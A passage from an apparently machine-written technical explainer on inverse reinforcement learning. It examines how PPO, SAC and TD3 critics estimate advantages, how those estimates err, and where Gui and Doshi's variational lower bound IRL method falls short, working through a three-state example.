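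The classifier's output also depends on the learner, for a different reason. If the learner acts at random and the expert and learner supply equally many state-action pairs, the best possible classifier gives 0.54 to *invest*, 0.70 to *wait* and 0.82 to *collect*. All three actions are optimal, but a random learner rarely reaches G, so a *collect* pair is more likely to have come from the expert. Once the learner matches the expert, all three score 0.5. The sigmoid of the advantage also gives these actions 0.5 if its values come from an optimal policy, so the two scores agree at the end of successful training but can differ widely before then.

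### Other functions of the advantage

The probability of optimality doesn't have to be an exponential or a sigmoid function. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization* (2021) defines it as exp((Q − C)/τ), where C is a constant large enough to keep the result below 1, but notes that any increasing function with values between 0 and 1 would do. Russo needs no such function because he conditions on a real event, the success of the whole run. Q and V are then probabilities of success, and Bayes' theorem multiplies the probability of each action by Q/V, or 1 + A/V. If two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505 and the agent initially chooses evenly between them, the probability of the better one rises only from 0.5 to 0.505.

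*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves that multiplying a policy's action probabilities by any non-negative, increasing function of the advantage over that policy, then rescaling them to sum to 1, gives a policy at least as good as the old one. Its experiments mostly need only a label for whether the advantage is at least zero. In *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, Zhou and Levine (2026) object that a yes-or-no label discards information about how good an action is. They aim instead for the old policy multiplied by exp(A/β), which is the best policy when moving away from the old one carries a penalty of strength β.

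The exponential is also more sensitive to errors in the estimated values. An overestimate of 3 multiplies its weight by about 20, whereas the sigmoid levels off near 1. Foffano and colleagues therefore expected the exponential to do better where values are easy to estimate and the sigmoid to do better where they are hard. On simulated running, the easier case, the exponential averaged 4865 and the sigmoid 4642. This difference of 223 is larger than the reported spread of either score (about 160). On simulated walking, the harder case, the sigmoid averaged 3845 and the exponential 3794, a difference well within the spread. The results therefore support only the expectation that the exponential does better where values are easy to estimate.

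These methods use the advantage to improve a policy, so an action only has to be better than what the policy does now. In IRL the question is whether the expert's action was the best one available, so it matters a great deal which policy V is computed for.

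## How do PPO, SAC and TD3 supply the advantage, and how wrong can it be?

PPO, SAC and TD3 supply the advantage of the learner's current policy, not of the expert's policy or an optimal one, and their estimates can be far off. Gui and Doshi used TD3 for four simulated robots that hop, walk or run, PPO for landing a simulated spacecraft, and SAC for robot arms that assist a person. Each algorithm's critic estimates a different quantity, so V has to be obtained differently in each.

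| Algorithm | What the critic learns | State value V(s) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | V | the critic's output |
| SAC | two soft action values, Q₁ and Q₂ | E[min(Q₁(s,a), Q₂(s,a)) − α log π(a\|s)] |
| TD3 | two action values, Q₁ and Q₂ | min(Q₁(s,π(s)), Q₂(s,π(s))) |

Given V, the one-step advantage estimate is r + γV(s′) − V(s) for all three algorithms. Gui and Doshi give only this formula. The expressions for V in SAC and TD3 follow from those algorithms' training targets.

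### PPO and generalized advantage estimation

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) runs the learner for a fixed number of steps and estimates the advantage of each action it took (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*). PPO then updates the policy as other actor-critic algorithms do, but limits how far one update can move the policy. The critic learns V by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and a target computed from the observed rewards.

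PPO can also use several observed rewards before it relies on the critic. Write δₜ for the one-step estimate at step t. The estimate from k steps is

Âₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹δₜ₊ₖ₋₁ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ)

The values in between cancel, as they do in shaping. *Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analyse, takes a weighted average of these estimates, where each additional step multiplies the weight by λ, a number between 0 and 1. The average simplifies to

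Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0 this is the one-step estimate, and at λ = 1 it is the whole observed return minus V(sₜ). PPO stops the sum at the end of the recorded segment.

The three-state example shows how λ trades variance against bias. A learner that acts at random has state values of 1.46 in S, 3.25 in M and 5 in G. After *invest*, it quits half the time, and otherwise it waits and then collects or leaves with equal probability. At λ = 1, the estimates for *invest* in these three cases are −0.66, 5.64 and −2.46. Weighted by how often each case occurs, they average 0.46, the true advantage, but any single run gives a poor estimate. At λ = 0, the estimate is 0.46 every time because V(M) averages over what the learner might do later. If V(M) is wrong, the estimate at λ = 0 is wrong every time, while the average at λ = 1 is still correct.

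Longer estimates are less suitable for demonstrations. In a demonstration, the expert also chooses the steps after *invest*, so λ = 1 always gives 5.64, the expert's return minus the learner's value. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that an uncorrected multi-step target is unbiased only for runs of the policy whose value the critic is estimating. If a careless demonstrator invested, waited and then left, *invest* would get −2.46 because of a mistake two steps later. Gui and Doshi's formula, the λ = 0 case, avoids mixing in later actions but relies more heavily on V(s′) than any other setting of λ.

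### SAC and TD3

Soft actor-critic (SAC) gives the learner a bonus for randomness in addition to its reward, weighted by the temperature α. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes the common version. An earlier version had a separate network for V, which was later found unnecessary. We can instead recover V by averaging min(Q₁,Q₂) − α log π(a|s) over actions drawn from the learner's policy.

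Kleuker and colleagues point out that Q − V does not generally average zero in SAC. V includes the current state's entropy bonus and Q does not, so the average is −α times the policy's entropy. If a policy picks evenly between two equally good actions at α = 1, Q − V is −0.69 for both, and each gets a sigmoid score of 1/3 instead of 1/2. When entropy is negative, as it can be with continuous actions, the scores rise instead. Kleuker and colleagues remove the shift by subtracting the average Q instead of V.

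TD3's policy is deterministic, so it always takes the same action π(s) in a given state, and V(s) is the value of that action. An expert's action has a positive advantage if the critic's value for it is higher than for π(s). Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, train TD3's two critics towards the same target, r + γ min(Q₁(s′,π(s′)), Q₂(s′,π(s′))). TD3 also adds a little random noise to the action in this target, so that nearby actions get similar values, and trains the actor on the first critic alone (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

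SAC and TD3 take the minimum of two critics because a single critic tends to overestimate. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the critic's error for each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher of the two estimates averages 0.5, so a policy that follows the critic tends to choose actions the critic overestimates. Fujimoto and colleagues tested for overestimation in DDPG, the algorithm that TD3 improves on, using two simulated robots. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return from 1,000 episodes of the current policy. DDPG's critic clearly overestimated, and taking the minimum of two critics greatly reduced the overestimation.

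The minimum of the two critics' estimates can also be too low. Fujimoto and colleagues accept this because the policy avoids actions with low estimated values, so underestimates tend not to spread. Their argument covers actions the learner chooses, but in IRL the critics must also evaluate the expert's actions, which may lead to states the learner has rarely visited. The two estimates are likely to differ more there, and the expected minimum of two noisy estimates falls as the noise increases. TD3 could therefore give an expert's action a low advantage merely because the learner has rarely visited the states that follow.

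SAC and TD3 could also supply Q(s,a) − V(s) without using the recorded next state. Gui and Doshi need the one-step form because it contains the reward as a separate term, which lets them train the reward network through the advantage.

### Whose advantage is it?

A critic predicts the return the learner will get if it keeps following its current policy. The table below gives exact advantages for three learners in the three-state example, so none of the differences come from critic error.

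| Learner | invest | take | wait | quit | collect | leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0 | −6.1 | 0 | −7 | 0 | −10 |
| Random everywhere | +0.46 | −0.46 | +1.25 | −1.25 | +5 | −5 |
| Random in S and M, always leaves in G | −0.55 | +0.55 | −1 | +1 | +10 | 0 |

The random learner's advantages rank the actions correctly in every state, although *invest* is only slightly ahead. For the learner that always leaves in G, the order is wrong in both S and M. The expert waited because it was going to collect, but this learner will earn nothing in the state that waiting leads to, so quitting for 2 is better for it.

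In ordinary reinforcement learning, this problem tends to correct itself. *Collect* has an advantage of +10, so the learner soon starts collecting. *Wait* becomes better than *quit* once the learner collects more than 22 per cent of the time, and *invest* becomes better than *take* at about 27 per cent. In IRL, however, the learner optimises the reward inferred so far. If that reward does not yet favour *collect*, the learner keeps leaving, and the advantages of the earlier steps stay in the wrong order.

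The learner's advantage becomes the optimal advantage only when the learner is optimal for the current reward. Before then, good actions late in an episode are generally easier to recognise than good actions that pay off only if the learner also acts well afterwards. (Some work on language models deliberately measures advantages under a separate policy instead.)

SAC and TD3 learn from a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps, many of which come from earlier versions of the policy. Their standard targets still estimate the current policy's value, because they use the current policy to choose the action in s′. Kleuker and colleagues note that this fails for a V network trained directly on stored steps, because such a network learns the value of the older policies that produced the data.

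### Errors in the two state values

The critic's errors come on top of all this. Let e(s) be the amount by which the critic overestimates V(s). The one-step estimate is then off by

γe(s′) − e(s)

This has the same form as potential-based shaping, with e as the potential, so the errors do not change how whole courses of action rank, but they affect the single-step scores that Gui and Doshi's method uses.

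The term −e(s) is the same for every action in s, so it can't affect their order. Schulman and colleagues show that it also adds no bias to a policy update. It does affect a sigmoid score, which depends on the level of the advantage. In the three-state example with otherwise optimal values, overestimating V(S) by 3 lowers the score of *invest* from 0.5 to 0.05, although *invest* is still the best action in S.

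Errors in V(s′) are more serious because different actions lead to different next states. If the critic estimates V(M) as 2 instead of 9, the advantage of *invest* becomes −1 + 0.9 × 2 − 7.1 = −6.3. *Take* ends the episode, so its advantage stays at −6.1 and it now looks better. Any underestimate of V(M) greater than about 6.8 reverses the order.

If the critic is wrong by the same amount everywhere, most of the error cancels. At γ = 0.99, overestimating every state by 10 lowers the advantage estimate by only 0.1. But there is no next state when an episode ends, so the estimate for the last action falls by the full 10. A uniform overestimate therefore favours actions that continue the episode over actions that end it.

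Small errors in V can accumulate into large ones because the critic learns partly from its own predictions. Fujimoto and colleagues show that the estimated value equals the expected return minus the discounted sum of the errors remaining at later steps. A remaining error of 0.1 in the same direction at every step can add up to 10 at γ = 0.99. They also note that each update reduces the error only on the small batch of data it uses, with no guarantee for other states. This is a particular concern for expert states that the learner has not yet reached.

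### Chance and a changing reward

Even a perfect critic gives noisy one-step advantage estimates when transitions are random. In Santana's problem, the optimal values of the hard ground and the sand are 8.78 and 10. If an attempt to reach the sand succeeds, its estimate is 0.9 × 10 − 8.78 = +0.22. If it fails, the estimate is −0.88. Choosing to stay on the hard ground is a mistake, but if the agent slips onto the sand, the estimate is also +0.22. Neither action earns a reward, so the estimate depends only on where the agent ends up. Averaging over many recordings of the same state and action would reduce the noise, but a short demonstration may contain only one.

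The critic must also track a changing reward. Gui and Doshi update the reward and the policy in parallel to avoid solving a full planning problem for each candidate reward. The formula r + γV(s′) − V(s) therefore combines the newest reward with values the critic learned under earlier rewards.

This can break the invariance to shaping. Suppose the critic has learned the correct values for the original reward in the three-state example, 7.1 in S and 9 in M. The reward network then changes to the shaped version, in which *invest* pays −10 and *take* still pays 1. The true advantages stay the same, but until the critic learns that M is now worth 19, it estimates the advantage of *invest* as −10 + 0.9 × 9 − 7.1 = −9 and that of *take* as −6.1. The wrong action gets the higher estimate, even though both rewards explain the expert equally well.

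SAC and TD3 also lag because they compute their targets from slowly changing copies of the critics, which makes training more stable. In SAC, as Haarnoja and colleagues describe it, the replay buffer also stores each step's reward. An IRL method has to recompute those rewards whenever the reward network changes, or the critic will keep learning from outdated ones.

### How accurate are real critics?

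*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom et al., 2018) tested the critics of PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO, on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. On held-out steps, the critics closely matched the targets they were trained to predict, but were off by about 50 per cent from the true value of the policy. This can happen because the targets contain the critic's own earlier predictions. The critics were still useful, since agents trained with one earned almost ten times as much reward as agents trained without one.

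An error of 50 per cent can still leave actions in the right order. In the three-state example, halving V(M) keeps *invest* ahead of *take* because the gap between them is wide. Ranking actions is harder for robots that choose a new action many times a second, because a single action usually changes the return very little. If a state is worth 100 and two actions differ by 1, an error of about 1 per cent in the value of one next state can reverse their order. Ilyas and colleagues did not measure how well the critics ranked actions.

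Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured this in *VinePPO* for language models that solve competition mathematics problems. A state is the problem plus the solution so far, an action is the next piece of text, and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The value of a partial solution is therefore the probability that the model finishes it correctly. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they estimated the true value of each partial solution by having the model complete it 256 times. They then compared PPO's critic with a simpler method that needs no critic and instead averages the results of a few fresh completions (nine by default).

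| Test | PPO's critic | Averaging fresh completions |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions within 0.05 of the true value | rises to 65% during training | 70–90% throughout |
| Picking the best of five next steps (chance is 20%) | close to chance for most of training | high accuracy throughout |

The reference values are uncertain by up to about 0.03, so even a perfect critic would sometimes miss the 0.05 margin. But both methods were scored against the same reference values, so this uncertainty does not explain the gap between them. Near-ties do not explain the gap either. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely change the chance of success, which makes the best of five hard to pick, but averaging completions identified it on the same choices.

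This critic looked well trained by the usual measure, *explained variance*, which is the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for. It was between 0.7 and 0.9 across tasks. But a critic can score well on this measure by predicting which problems are easy. Suppose half the problems have a success rate of 0.9 and half 0.1, while alternative steps within a problem differ by 0.02. A critic that predicts only each problem's success rate will account for almost all the variation in value, but it will miss the differences between steps, which are the only part useful for judging an expert's actions.

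The critic also became less accurate later in a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization, whereas later steps are more varied. If this is right, a critic trained on a much weaker learner's experience would be similarly inaccurate on an expert's states. The experiment used one type of task and a reward only at the end, so its figures don't apply directly to TD3 on simulated robots, but it does show that a critic can pass the standard check and still be nearly useless for comparing actions.

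With fresh completions in place of the critic, the 7-billion-parameter model also reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates and about 1.5 times less computing time. The method works because a language model can restart from any partial solution. It would also work in a simulator that can return to a recorded state, but a physical robot usually can't restart in the middle of a movement.

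Another possible remedy is to train the critic on advantages directly, so that large values do not obscure small differences between actions. Kleuker and colleagues tried this with SAC on fourteen control tasks and games, in about 27,000 training runs. Direct training improved neither the returns nor the algorithm's robustness to its settings. Training the critic on multi-step returns from the replay buffer did help, mainly in continuous control. They compared the learners' returns, not the accuracy of the advantages, so direct training might still rank actions better. A learner can correct a misjudged action by trying it again, but an IRL method that scores a fixed set of demonstrations has to rely on the critic's estimate.

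## How does the variational lower bound method use the advantage to learn a reward?

VLB-IRL, Gui and Doshi's variational lower bound method, uses the advantage to turn a candidate reward into a probability that a recorded action was optimal. It then adjusts the reward until this probability agrees with the output of a classifier that determines which actions count as optimal. The critic's state values help translate the classifier's output into a reward.

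### From reward to optimality

Gui and Doshi model each step as a chain of random variables. The state and action determine a distribution over rewards, a reward r comes from that distribution, and r determines the probability of the optimality variable O. Levine's model also uses O but takes the reward as known, whereas here the learner has to find it.

The reward distribution might be a Gaussian whose mean μ and standard deviation ς depend on the state and action. The method samples a reward by drawing ε from a standard normal distribution and setting r = μ + ςε. This *reparameterization trick* puts all the randomness into ε, so training can adjust μ and ς by following the gradient through r.

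In the chain, the state and action influence O only through the reward:

p(O|r,s,a) = p(O|r)

Averaging over the possible rewards gives the probability of optimality for a state-action pair:

p(O|s,a) = ∫ p(O|r) p(r|s,a) dr

### The lower bound

The next step is to write down the probability of a recorded trajectory τ. It contains the probability of the first state s₁ and, for every step, a prior probability p(a) for the action, the transition probability and a sum over the two values of O:

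log p(τ) = log p(s₁) + Σₜ log Σ_O p(O|s,a) p(s′|s,a) p(a)

Gui and Doshi then introduce a *variational distribution* q(O|r), an adjustable approximation to p(O|s,a). Multiplying and dividing by q turns the sum over O into an average under q. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

log p(τ) ≥ log p(s₁) + Σₜ [−KL(q(O|r)‖p(O|s,a)) + log p(s′|s,a) + log p(a)]

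The right-hand side is the variational lower bound. The sampled reward appears only in the KL divergence, so changing the reward raises the bound only by bringing q closer to p(O|s,a) (Theorem 1 of the paper). The method brings them closer for single state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories because estimates from long trajectories have high variance.

### Two estimates of the same probability

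Gui and Doshi replace p(O|s,a) with the output C(s,a) of a classifier trained to separate the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. They call this output the true distribution, although it measures how closely a pair resembles the expert's.

For q, they first try exp(r). Setting exp(r) equal to a classifier output of 0.8 gives r = log 0.8 = −0.22. Since C is below 1, every reward found in this way is negative. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, examine this reward in adversarial imitation. It charges the learner for every step, so it can't express a bonus for staying alive, which tasks such as walking need. Gui and Doshi drop exp(r) for a different reason, the one illustrated by *invest* and *wait* in the three-state example: an optimal path may include steps with low rewards. They replace it with the sigmoid of the one-step advantage estimate:

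q(O=1|r) = σ(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

The reward is still a separate term, so training can change r while the critic's values stay fixed. The sigmoid form also allows rewards of either sign.

Theorem 2 is meant to justify using q in place of p(O|s,a). Write f(r) for p(O=1|r) and suppose its second derivative never exceeds M in size. Then

|p(O=1|s,a) − q(O=1|E[r])| ≤ M·Var(r)

The proof expands f around the average reward. For a sigmoid, M is about 0.096, so a reward with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.024. But because the proof defines q as the same function f, it only bounds the error from averaging the reward before applying f instead of afterwards. It doesn't show that the sigmoid of the advantage is close to the classifier's output, which training has to achieve.

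The theorem does give a reason to keep the variance of the reward small. Together with the bound, it leads to an objective to minimise:

Σₜ [KL(σ(r + γV(s′) − V(s)) ‖ C(s,a)) + λVar(r)]

Here λ is the weight of the variance penalty. The formula printed in the paper differs from this one in two important ways, discussed below.

### One update, worked through

Suppose the classifier's output for an expert pair is C = 0.8, the critic's values are V(s) = 3 and V(s′) = 4, and γ = 0.9. Ignore the variance penalty. If the current reward is 0, the advantage estimate is 0 + 3.6 − 3 = 0.6. Its sigmoid is 0.65, and KL(0.65‖0.8) is about 0.064. The derivative of the divergence with respect to the reward is

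q(1 − q) × [r + γV(s′) − V(s) − logit C]

which is −0.18 at r = 0. Gradient descent therefore raises the reward, until the bracket is zero:

r = logit(0.8) + 3 − 3.6 = 0.79

If the critic's value for the next state were 2 instead, the solution would be 2.59. The learned reward rises by exactly as much as the discounted future value falls.

The factor q(1 − q) can slow training when the critic is badly wrong. If V(s) were 13 instead of 3, the advantage estimate at r = 0 would be −9.4 and the derivative would be only −0.0009. The derivative would be 200 times smaller even though the reward would be about 14 times further from its solution.

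Gui and Doshi argue that their choice of divergence, with q in the first position, is mode-seeking and therefore more robust to noisy demonstrations. For a single pair, the order doesn't change the solution, because the divergence is zero at q = C either way. The order matters when the reward network can't fit every pair. Suppose the network has to give the same score to two pairs whose classifier outputs are 0.99 and 0.5. The best score is 0.91 with q first (the sigmoid of the average logit) and 0.745 with q second (the ordinary average). Extreme outputs therefore have more influence under the paper's choice. This helps with noise only if the classifier is more confident about good actions than about the demonstrator's mistakes, but both are labeled 1 in its training data.

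### The algorithm

Algorithm 1 follows the adversarial loop described earlier, with two changes. First, it stores the learner's new trajectories in a buffer with its past ones, and trains the classifier on a random minibatch of pairs from this buffer and another from the demonstrations. Second, it then updates a separate reward network to bring the sigmoid of the advantage closer to the classifier's output. The policy then improves on the new reward.

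Gui and Doshi give two reasons for the buffer. First, standard training assumes independent samples, but consecutive steps from one policy resemble each other. Drawing pairs at random from many trajectories reduces this correlation. Second, training on older pairs keeps the classifier able to recognise behaviour that the learner has since abandoned.

The reward network and the classifier are both small, with two hidden layers each. The layers have 16 units for the lander and the simulated hopping robot, and 32 for the other walking and running robots. The classifier takes only a state and an action as input. AIRL's classifier also requires the probability of the action under the learner's policy, so AIRL can't use a deterministic algorithm such as TD3.

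The algorithm's listing does not specify which pairs the reward update uses. The bound is for the likelihood of the expert's trajectories, which suggests that the update uses the expert pairs. But a network trained only on those pairs would get no direct information about actions the expert avoids, so its rewards for them would depend on how it generalises. Using both minibatches would avoid this problem but depart further from the derivation.

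### The likelihood does not contain the reward

The objections from here on come from working through the paper's own equations and not from a published critique. The most basic one concerns the likelihood itself. Since O is either 0 or 1, its two probabilities sum to 1 and vanish from the formula for log p(τ):

log p(τ) = log p(s₁) + Σₜ [log p(s′|s,a) + log p(a)]

None of these terms contains the reward. The model draws the expert's actions from the prior p(a), which does not depend on what the expert wants. The demonstrations are therefore equally likely under a reward the expert pursues and one the expert avoids.

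The gap between the likelihood and its lower bound then equals the sum of the KL divergences. In the worked update, the gap for that step shrinks from 0.064 to 0 as the reward rises to 0.79, while the likelihood doesn't change. Gui and Doshi say the bound's unknown tightness is a limitation. By their equations, the bound is exact whenever q equals p(O|s,a), but reaching that point doesn't make the reward a better explanation of the data, because the method learns only by matching q to the classifier.

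In most Bayesian methods, the reward does affect the likelihood. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same exponential model of the expert's choices as Ramachandran and Amir. In the three-state example, the expert's path has probability 0.997 under the original reward but only 0.125 under a reward of zero everywhere, so the demonstration is evidence for the original reward over the zero reward.

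The loss that Bajgar and colleagues minimise has two terms. One is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, and the other is the KL divergence from the inferred distribution over rewards to a prior. To avoid solving a planning problem for every candidate reward, they learn a distribution over Q* and recover the reward from it:

r(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γE[maxₐ′ Q*(s′,a′)]

VLB-IRL also obtains a reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state, but it uses the classifier's output to explain the expert's choices, whereas Bajgar's method uses Q*.

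Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also maximise a variational lower bound, which combines the log-likelihood of the demonstrations given the reward with a KL divergence to a prior. Their likelihood is higher for rewards under which the expert's returns are at least as good as the learner's across the whole distribution, not just on average. A reward that makes the learner look better than the expert therefore directly lowers the bound.

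Levine's model suggests repairing VLB-IRL by conditioning the likelihood on O = 1 at every step. Trajectories with high total rewards would then become more probable, so the demonstrations would again be evidence about the reward. The resulting method would be close to maximum entropy IRL and would no longer need a classifier to define which actions are optimal.

### Optimality no longer depends on the reward alone

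In the chain from state and action to reward to O, O depends only on the reward, so equal rewards must give equal probabilities of optimality. This is no longer true when q uses the advantage. In the three-state example, *wait* and *leave* both have a reward of 0, but with optimal state values their probabilities of optimality are σ(0) = 0.5 and σ(−10) ≈ 0.00005. The distribution written as q(O|r) therefore also depends on the states, which makes it q(O|r,s,s′).

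The lower bound still holds after this change, because Jensen's inequality allows q to depend on anything in the recorded trajectory, but the justification from Theorem 2 no longer does. Gui and Doshi point out that the error can't be bounded without the connection from state and action to reward to optimality, even if the reward has no variance. One version of their diagram includes a value alongside each reward, but the equations and the proof still use p(O|r).

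The dependence on s′ also means some steps have no exact solution when transitions are random. In Santana's problem, the advantage estimates of 0.22 and −0.88 for a successful and a failed attempt to reach the sand give scores of 0.55 and 0.29. The classifier gives the same output for both because its input doesn't include where the agent landed. If that output is 0.5, a perfect match would require a reward of −0.22 after a success and 0.88 after a failure. A reward network that takes only the state and action can give only one value for both. The errors nearly balance at a reward of 0, but some mismatch remains however long training continues.

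### The printed objective

Equation 10 of the paper, the objective that Algorithm 1 refers to, contains an extra exponential. It defines the score as σ(exp(r + γV(s′) − V(s))), whereas Equation 9 applies the sigmoid directly to the advantage. An exponential is always positive, so the score as printed is always above 0.5.

| Advantage estimate | Score by Equation 9 | Score by Equation 10 |
|---|---|---|
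| −5 | 0.007 | 0.502 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.999 |

With Equation 10, the solution of the worked update would be −0.27 instead of 0.79. A classifier output of 0.2 would have no solution. The divergence would keep shrinking towards 0.22 as the reward fell, so training would push the reward down indefinitely, though with an ever smaller gradient. The same would happen at an output of 0.5, where a successful run is supposed to end.

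The variance term also has the wrong sign. Equation 10 is an expression to maximise, since it subtracts the KL divergence, but it adds λVar(r). With a positive λ, it therefore favours rewards with high variance, although Theorem 2 calls for a small variance. The printed expression can grow without limit because the variance is unbounded, while the divergence has an upper limit for any fixed classifier output strictly between 0 and 1 (1.61 at C = 0.8).

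Both are probably mistakes in the write-up. The proof of Theorem 3 uses the sigmoid without the exponential, and subtracting the variance would let Theorem 2 serve its purpose. It is harder to establish which formula produced the experimental results. Gui and Doshi describe the code as openly available in the text, but their footnote says it will be shared after acceptance. The rest of the analysis uses Equation 9.

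### The critic's values cancel

Suppose the critic's values stay fixed and the reward network matches the classifier exactly. Solving Equation 9 for the reward gives

r = logit C(s,a) + V(s) − γV(s′)

This reward is logit C with potential-based shaping, where the potential is Φ = −V. It therefore ranks policies exactly as logit C does. The exact solution would favour the same behaviour even if we replaced the critic's values with arbitrary bounded numbers, as long as they were zero once the episode had ended. With V = 0 everywhere, the reward is logit C, which has the same form as the reward Fu and colleagues compute from their classifier.

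The three-state example shows how the cancellation works. Suppose the classifier gives 0.8 to each of the expert's actions and 0.2 to each alternative, and V comes from the learner that acts at random. V is then 1.46 in S, 3.25 in M and 5 in G.

| Action | C | logit C | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| invest | 0.8 | 1.39 | −0.08 |
| take | 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.08 |
| wait | 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.14 |
| quit | 0.2 | −1.39 | 1.86 |
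| collect | 0.8 | 1.39 | 6.39 |
| leave | 0.2 | −1.39 | 3.61 |

The learned rewards of *take* and *quit* are higher than those of the expert's actions in the same states, as in the original problem. But the return of the expert's whole path is 5.22, compared with 0.08 for taking at once. Under logit C, the two returns are 3.76 and −1.39. Each is lower than the learned return by 1.46, the value of the starting state, so the two paths rank in the same order.

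Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, defined a distance between reward functions that is unaffected by shaping or multiplication by a positive constant. The distance between the exact solution and logit C is zero when rewards are written as functions of s, a and s′. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, quote a theorem that two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment only if they differ by shaping, positive scaling and moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing its average.

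One benefit of using the advantage is that the score doesn't depend on which shaped version of a reward the network has learned, because shaping leaves advantages unchanged. This holds provided V is the value of some fixed policy under that same version.

In practice, the cancellation is incomplete. The reward network is small, and logit C + V(s) − γV(s′) may be easier or harder for it to represent than logit C alone. The critic also changes during training, so different parts of the reward may reflect different versions of V. In both cases the critic affects the learned reward through approximation errors, not because its estimate of long-run value has become part of the expert's inferred goal.

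### What happens when the critic catches up

A further difficulty arises if V is the learner's true value under the learned reward, rather than held fixed. The learner's advantages then average zero in every state, so they can match logit C exactly only if logit C also averages zero over the actions the learner takes there. Most classifiers won't meet this condition. The example above does, because the random learner chooses equally often between actions with logits of 1.39 and −1.39.

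If a deterministic learner stays in one state forever and always takes the same action, that action's advantage is zero and its score is 0.5, whatever the reward. Once the critic is accurate, no constant reward can make the score match a classifier output of 0.8.

Suppose V starts at 0 and γ is 0.9. Matching the score gives a reward of 1.39. The critic's value then rises to 13.9, the discounted sum of receiving 1.39 at every step, which makes the advantage zero again. Matching the score again requires a reward of 2.77, after which the value rises to 27.7. If the classifier stayed the same, the reward and value would keep growing. If C were below 0.5, the same cycle would drive them down.

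Each round adds only shaping, which doesn't change the best behaviour, but the critic has to keep learning new values for the same task. The real algorithm makes small updates to the reward and policy in parallel, and the values stop growing if the classifier's output approaches 0.5. Gui and Doshi acknowledge that training can be unstable and attribute this to adversarial methods in general. The growing values would be an additional cause, specific to comparing an on-policy advantage with a classifier.

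### When the learner succeeds

Once the learner matches the expert, the best classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere, a general result for adversarial training from *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). VLB-IRL therefore inherits the problem that Fu and colleagues found in GAIL. The logit is zero and the exact solution becomes

r = V(s) − γV(s′)

This is shaping applied to a reward of zero. If the network extended the output of 0.5 to all six actions in the three-state example and V had the optimal values, the rewards would be −1 for *invest*, 7.1 for *take*, 0 for *wait*, 9 for *quit* and 10 for both *collect* and *leave*. All four paths from S would then return 7.1, so no policy would be better than any other, even though the individual rewards look informative.

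The buffer is the best defence against this because it still contains the learner's earlier mistakes. These keep the classifier informative for a while after the policy matches the expert. Suppose half of the buffer's pairs come from a random learner and half from a learner that matches the expert. The best classifier then outputs 0.52 for *invest*, 0.58 for *wait* and 0.62 for *collect*. It outputs 0 for *take*, *quit* and *leave*, which only the random learner chose, so the reward can still distinguish the expert's actions from the alternatives.

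Kostrikov and colleagues also trained their classifier from a replay buffer, so it compared the expert with a mixture of all the learner's policies so far, not just the latest one. In principle, weighting the stored pairs by how likely the current policy is to produce them would correct for this. They left the weights out because these are hard to estimate and can make training noisy, and found that the method worked well without them. For learning a reward, leaving them out also preserves the contrast with older behaviour.

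The protection weakens as good behaviour fills the buffer. If 1 per cent of the pairs come from the random learner, mistakes make up 0.5 per cent of the buffer. A minibatch of 256 learner pairs, the size used for most of the simulated robots, would then contain about one mistake. A finite buffer that discards its oldest contents would eventually contain no mistakes. The learned reward therefore depends on how long training runs and how much old behaviour the buffer keeps, neither of which is related to the expert's goals.

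### What Theorem 3 guarantees

Gui and Doshi use Theorem 3 to address the concern about uninformative rewards. The theorem states that the reward best explains the expert if p(O|s,a) is "maximal" and q equals p(O|s,a). Maximal means that, in every state, the expert's action has the highest probability of being optimal of all available actions. If q equals p(O|s,a), the expert's action also has the highest σ(A), and therefore the highest advantage.

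The proof is correct, but its assumption already contains most of the conclusion. When the classifier outputs 0.5 for every action, all actions tie for the highest probability, so every action, including the expert's, meets the condition and the reward is uninformative. To exclude that case, the theorem would have to require the expert's action to be strictly better. The classifier would also need to be reliable for actions that appear in neither dataset.

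Even a strict ranking within each state doesn't make the expert's policy optimal for the learned reward. Suppose an imperfect classifier has these outputs in the three-state example:

| State | Expert's action | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| S | invest, 0.4 | take, 0.3 |
| M | wait, 0.2 | quit, 0.1 |
| G | collect, 0.2 | leave, 0.1 |

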